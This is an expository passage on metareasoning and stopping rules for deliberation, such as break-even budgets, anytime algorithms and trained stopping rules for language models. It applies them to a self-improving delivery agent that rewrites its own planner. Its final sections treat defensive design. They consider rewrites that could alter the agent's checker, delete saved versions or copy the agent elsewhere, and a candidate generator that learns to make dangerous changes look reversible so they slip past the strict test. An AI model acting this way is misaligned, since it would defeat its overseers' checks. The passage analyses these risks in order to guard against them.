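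A small fixed budget can also be best when thinking is dangerous. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes a simulated agent on a grid where the wind moves it while it thinks, mostly away from its goal. An agent that thought for one to three steps at the start and never again did almost as well as possible. An agent with a more sophisticated rule estimated the value of each further step of thought. It did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried it somewhere unfamiliar, where it had to think again and drifted further. However, the best fixed number of steps varied between environments, and the agent couldn't know it in advance.

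### Searching until the cost equals the gain

Under a break-even budget, the agent searches until it has lost as much by searching as it would gain from the rewrite, then quits. It doesn't need to estimate how long a proof will take.

Deciding when to stop searching is a version of the ski rental problem, which Weinberg (2022) describes in *Lecture 14*. A skier can rent skis for each trip or buy them once, but doesn't know how many trips there will be. Searching for another hour is like renting for another trip. Quitting is like buying, because the agent gives up the gain once and then spends no more time searching.

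Suppose an agent loses *c* for each hour it searches, would gain *G* from the rewrite, and would need *D* hours to find the proof. Its total loss is what it loses by searching plus any gain it gives up.

- If *cD* is at most *G*, the agent finds the proof and loses *cD*. Quitting at the start would have lost *G*, so the agent has done as well as possible.
- If *cD* is more than *G*, the agent loses *G* by searching and another *G* by quitting, or 2*G* in all. Quitting at the start would have lost only *G*.

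The agent therefore never loses more than twice as much as it would have with perfect foresight, and no other fixed quitting point has a better worst case. Suppose the agent quits after losing *x*, just before the proof would have arrived. Its total loss is *x* + *G*, while the lowest possible loss was the smaller of *x* and *G*. The total is at least twice that minimum, and exactly twice only when *x* equals *G*.

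Choosing the quitting time at random improves the guarantee. Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz (2008) give *e*/(*e* − 1), or about 1.58, as the best possible average ratio for random rules. If the break-even point is ten hours, the best random rule quits before 6.2 hours half the time.

The gain usually shrinks during the search, and the rule can allow for this. In the earlier example of an agent with a life of 1,000 steps and a time share of one half, the new planner would gain 200 if the agent had it from the start. Each step of delay loses 0.5 in ordinary work and 0.2 in benefit from the new planner. These losses reach 200 after about 286 steps, 143 of them spent searching. If the agent quits then, it has lost 143 by searching and 200 by keeping the old planner. The total of 343 is about 1.7 times the 200 it would have lost by quitting at once.

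The guarantee holds only if the gain is real. If the new planner is no better than the old one, the agent loses *G* for no benefit, when it would have lost nothing by quitting at the start. An agent that keeps receiving worthless candidates could spend its whole life searching, so the designer also needs to limit the total search time.

An agent with good information can do much better than the break-even rule. In the earlier example, a proof is worth 160 and the agent could find it only in the first 100 hours. The break-even budget is 160 hours, so when there is no proof, an agent following the rule searches for 60 hours after success has become impossible. That agent loses 25 on average, while one that stops at 100 hours gains 5.

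### Watching the answer improve

An anytime algorithm always has an answer available and usually improves it as it runs. Many route planners work this way. The agent can check the current answer and decide whether to continue, instead of fixing the running time in advance.

To do this, Hansen and Zilberstein use a performance profile, a table of how likely the algorithm is to reach each level of quality after a given amount of further work. Suppose the depot agent has a list of stops worth 60. Each minute of planning subtracts 4 from the agent's score and has an even chance of raising the list's value to 80, after which it can't improve. The best fixed planning time is two minutes, which gives an average score of 75 − 8 = 67. If the agent instead checks the list after every minute and stops when the value reaches 80, it plans for two minutes on average, and its average score is 80 − 8 = 72.

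Checking can also take time. In this example, the agent makes two checks on average, so checking every minute is worthwhile only if each check reduces the payoff by less than 2.5. Hansen and Zilberstein show how to work out in advance both when to check and when to stop. If checks don't reduce the payoff, the work is proportional to the number of time steps times the square of the number of quality levels. With 20 levels and 100 steps, that is about 40,000 small calculations. While running, the agent only has to look up the answer in a table.

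Getting the profile is harder. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, point out that a designer may have to solve over a thousand sample problems to completion, which can take days or weeks, and repeat this if the algorithm changes. This is a serious problem for a self-improving agent, since every rewrite of its planner may make the profile obsolete.

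Their alternative is to fit a curve to the improvement so far in the current run and use it to predict the rest. They tested this on finding short tours of 50 to 90 cities. With a rule that looked ahead to the best predicted stopping time, the fitted curve lost 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of the best possible utility, compared with 1.8 to 3.7 per cent for a profile prepared in advance. With a myopic rule, the fitted curve lost 14 to 37 per cent and the profile lost 34 to 57 per cent.

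A curve of this kind helps little in a proof search, but the depot agent can use one to decide when today's list of stops is good enough, which may leave more time for the search.

### Looking further ahead

The myopic policy considers only the next computation, and the blinkered policy considers only computations about one option, so neither needs a full profile. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* applies a one-step rule to an agent that plans as it moves. The agent keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action. It assumes that another round of planning will lower each bound by no more than the last round did, and estimates how likely this is to change its choice.

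The calculation is quick because its time grows only linearly with the number of actions. On a grid where the wind changed at random but didn't move the agent while it thought, the rule did better than the best fixed budget at every penalty tested for thinking and acting. Looking several steps ahead made the results worse because prediction errors accumulated, although in principle it should have helped.

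### Solving the whole problem exactly

An exact solution treats thinking as one more action. Each state combines the state of the world with the planner's complete internal state, and at each step the agent either thinks or follows its current plan. The best policy for this enlarged problem is the optimal stopping rule.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* proves that this problem is P-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and that extra processors probably can't speed it up much.

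The earlier result that optimal metareasoning takes at most polynomially longer than planning is less useful than it sounds, because the method in the proof lists the planner's internal states by running the planner until it finishes. By then the agent has its answer and no longer needs to know when to stop. Without this list, the agent would have to learn how its planner behaves by running it many times, which takes even longer.

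Einav and Fehling study a smaller problem, in which the agent chooses which of several methods to try before acting and can't interrupt any of them. They prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, like the metareasoning problems described earlier, but give an algorithm that is practical when the costs and time limits are small whole numbers.

One of their examples shows how little an exact solution may gain. Doing nothing costs 2. The agent can try two methods, each of which produces a solution with an uncertain cost, and it can try the same method more than once. Trying a method is free in this example:

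| Method | Chance of cost 0 | Chance of cost 1 | Chance of cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40% |

With only one try, the agent should use A, which has an average loss of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for B. With three tries, it should start with B, because it still has two chances to improve on a bad result. But starting with B only reduces the average loss from 0.157 to 0.153, so the agent would do better to start with A if the exact calculation took any noticeable time.

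### Learning when to stop

A designer can also train a stopping rule on past problems, so that most of the work happens before the agent has to decide. Callaway and colleagues start from two quantities that are easier to calculate than the true value of a computation: the benefit of one computation followed by a decision, which is usually an underestimate, and the benefit of perfect information, which is an overestimate. Their rule takes a weighted average of these and a third quantity, the benefit of perfect information about only what the computation concerns. It then subtracts the cost of the computation, multiplied by another weight to allow for later computations.

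In the earlier choice between two planners, the first trial had no value under the myopic rule, and perfect information was worth 0.045. Suppose each trial costs 0.01. If the agent weights each of those values by one half and multiplies the cost by 1.5, it estimates the trial's net value as 0.0225 − 0.015 = 0.0075. This is positive, so the agent correctly runs the trial. These weights are invented, but Callaway and colleagues find good ones by trying different weights on simulated problems.

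In tests with two to five options, the trained rule got 99.1 per cent of the best possible score. A neural network trained on over 200,000 practice problems, without these quantities to guide it, got about 88 per cent. However, the time needed to calculate the exact benefit of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the method needs an exact model of the agent's own computations.

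*Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) removes the need for such a model by training a neural network to decide when a simulated robot should stop planning and carry out its plan. The network's inputs are a few facts about the problem and the planner's progress. It can also switch the planner to a faster but less accurate setting. If the robot reaches a situation its plan doesn't cover, it follows a default policy.

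On 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated worlds, a treasure hunt and a race track, this rule had lower total costs than versions that estimated the quality of the plan directly. One of those versions measured the plan's quality accurately before every decision, which raised the cost of thinking by 50 to 100 per cent. In the treasure hunt, that version learned to stop almost immediately. The test and training problems came from the same generator, so the results don't show how the rule would do in an unfamiliar world.

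### When should a language model stop reasoning?

Language models often continue reasoning after they have found the right answer. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, interrupted a model several times as it worked out a person's age. Its answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. The model had the correct answer, 109, after 512 tokens but continued to 1,060. A rule that stopped as soon as two answers in a row agreed would have returned 99.

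Dong and colleagues compared a trained stopping rule with a fixed token budget on 15 combinations of model and task. They first tested both on questions with known answers and kept only the settings they could certify to lose at most 5 per cent of questions. A question is lost if the model gets it wrong by stopping early but would have answered it correctly after full reasoning. The trained rule saved 22.7 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 20.5 per cent for the fixed budget. The trained rule saved 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget on one set of arithmetic problems, but 14.3 points less on a set of multiple-choice questions.

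*Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a limit for giving up, so the model stops either when it is confident enough to answer or when further reasoning seems unlikely to help. An agent searching for proofs needs the second limit more, since many of its searches will fail.

Training makes a larger difference when the environment changes while the agent reasons. In Schneider and colleagues' real-time games, a model trained with a fixed reasoning limit for each move did about as well as their own model at 400 tokens per game update. At 50 tokens, the fixed-limit model lost 43 per cent of its reward on familiar kinds of task and 54 per cent on a new kind, while theirs lost 18 and 31 per cent. They also tested Wen and colleagues' two-model design, which they built from a model trained in games that paused while it reasoned. It averaged 18 per cent of the available reward on the new tasks.

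### What training doesn't guarantee

A trained rule depends on the problems it learned from. In Schneider and colleagues' tests on Snake at 50 tokens per update, gradually increasing the speed during training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85 on familiar tasks, but only from 0.57 to 0.60 on a new one. A certificate also depends on the questions used to produce it. When Dong and colleagues certified a stopping rule or budget on one set of questions and used it on another, losses exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recertifying on the new questions brought losses back under the limit every time, but this requires new questions with known answers.

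The agent has the least data on rare, serious decisions. Suppose one decision in 1,000 could disable the depot agent's own checks. A record of 10,000 decisions contains only about ten of these. Even if the agent got all ten right, its true error rate on such decisions could be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A 5 per cent limit on errors over all decisions doesn't help either, because the agent could get every serious decision wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate.

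### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Information needed | Cost to apply | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A time limit | Almost none | Deliberation never exceeds the limit | Stops too early on hard problems and too late on easy ones |
| Break-even budget | The cost of searching and the possible gain | Almost none | At most twice the best possible loss, if the gain is real | Long searches for proofs of worthless rewrites |
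| Monitoring | A performance profile, or the progress of the present run | Checking the answer and looking up a table | Best stopping time, if the profile is accurate | The profile is out of date after a rewrite |
| Limited lookahead | A prediction of what the next computations will change | A small calculation at each step | Best for one-step rules if returns diminish; otherwise none | Stops before a delayed gain |
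| Exact solution | A full model of the agent's own deliberation | Often as much as the original problem | Best possible policy | Takes longer than the deliberation it controls |
| Trained rule | Many similar problems | Long training, then very little | None, or a limit on average errors after certification | New kinds of problem and rare, serious decisions |

All of these rules except the exact solution can be tractable. But their guarantees mostly concern wasted time and missed gains, so none of them makes an agent safe if its fallback is to install an unproved rewrite that could do permanent damage.

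### Different rules for different rewrites

The evidence best supports using a rule that takes little computation for rewrites the agent can undo and a strict one for those it can't. For a reversible rewrite, such as a new order of deliveries that a dispatcher confirms each morning, the depot agent can test the change for a fixed time, install it if it does well, and restore the old version if it later does badly. For a rewrite that could alter the checker, delete the saved versions or copy the agent to another computer, the agent needs a proof or a statistical certificate with a very small chance of error. It can limit the search with a break-even budget, but it must reject the rewrite if the budget runs out. In both cases, the designer chooses the fallback before deliberation starts and keeps it where the agent can't change it.

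The main objection is that someone has to decide which rewrites are reversible. If the agent decides, a mistake in its reasoning can let a dangerous rewrite avoid the strict test. Whatever generates the candidates may also learn to make dangerous changes look reversible, if it learns that "reversible" ones get through more easily. A person could decide instead, but then the agent has to wait. A program can't decide reliably by predicting behaviour, because no program can work out from the code what every other program will do.

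A program can check what a rewrite has permission to change. The designer could list the files that the agent may edit under the rule that takes less computation, and treat every other change as irreversible. This check is easy to apply but covers only the agent's own software. A planner that can write only to its own files can still send a van onto a broken bridge, so the designer also has to limit what the planner can do in the world without confirmation.

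Even a few wrong labels can matter more than the quality of the strict test. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 irreversible rewrites, of which 100 are bad, and 2 per cent of both the good and the bad ones are mislabelled "reversible". Then 20 rewrites skip the strict test, including, on average, two bad ones that even a perfect proof gate would not stop.

Several reversible changes can also add up to an irreversible one. The depot agent might move its deliveries ten minutes earlier each week. It can undo any one change the next day, but after six months the customers have changed their working hours and the drivers have taken second jobs. Comparing each version with the original would show how far the timetable had moved, but restoring the original program wouldn't undo the changes that customers and drivers had made.

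Strictness also does harm when the agent urgently needs an irreversible change. If the bridge closes and the designer has provided no fallback, the agent may have to choose between an unproved planner and one it knows is sending vans the wrong way. Rejecting the new planner is then not safe, and a person may have to stop the vans.
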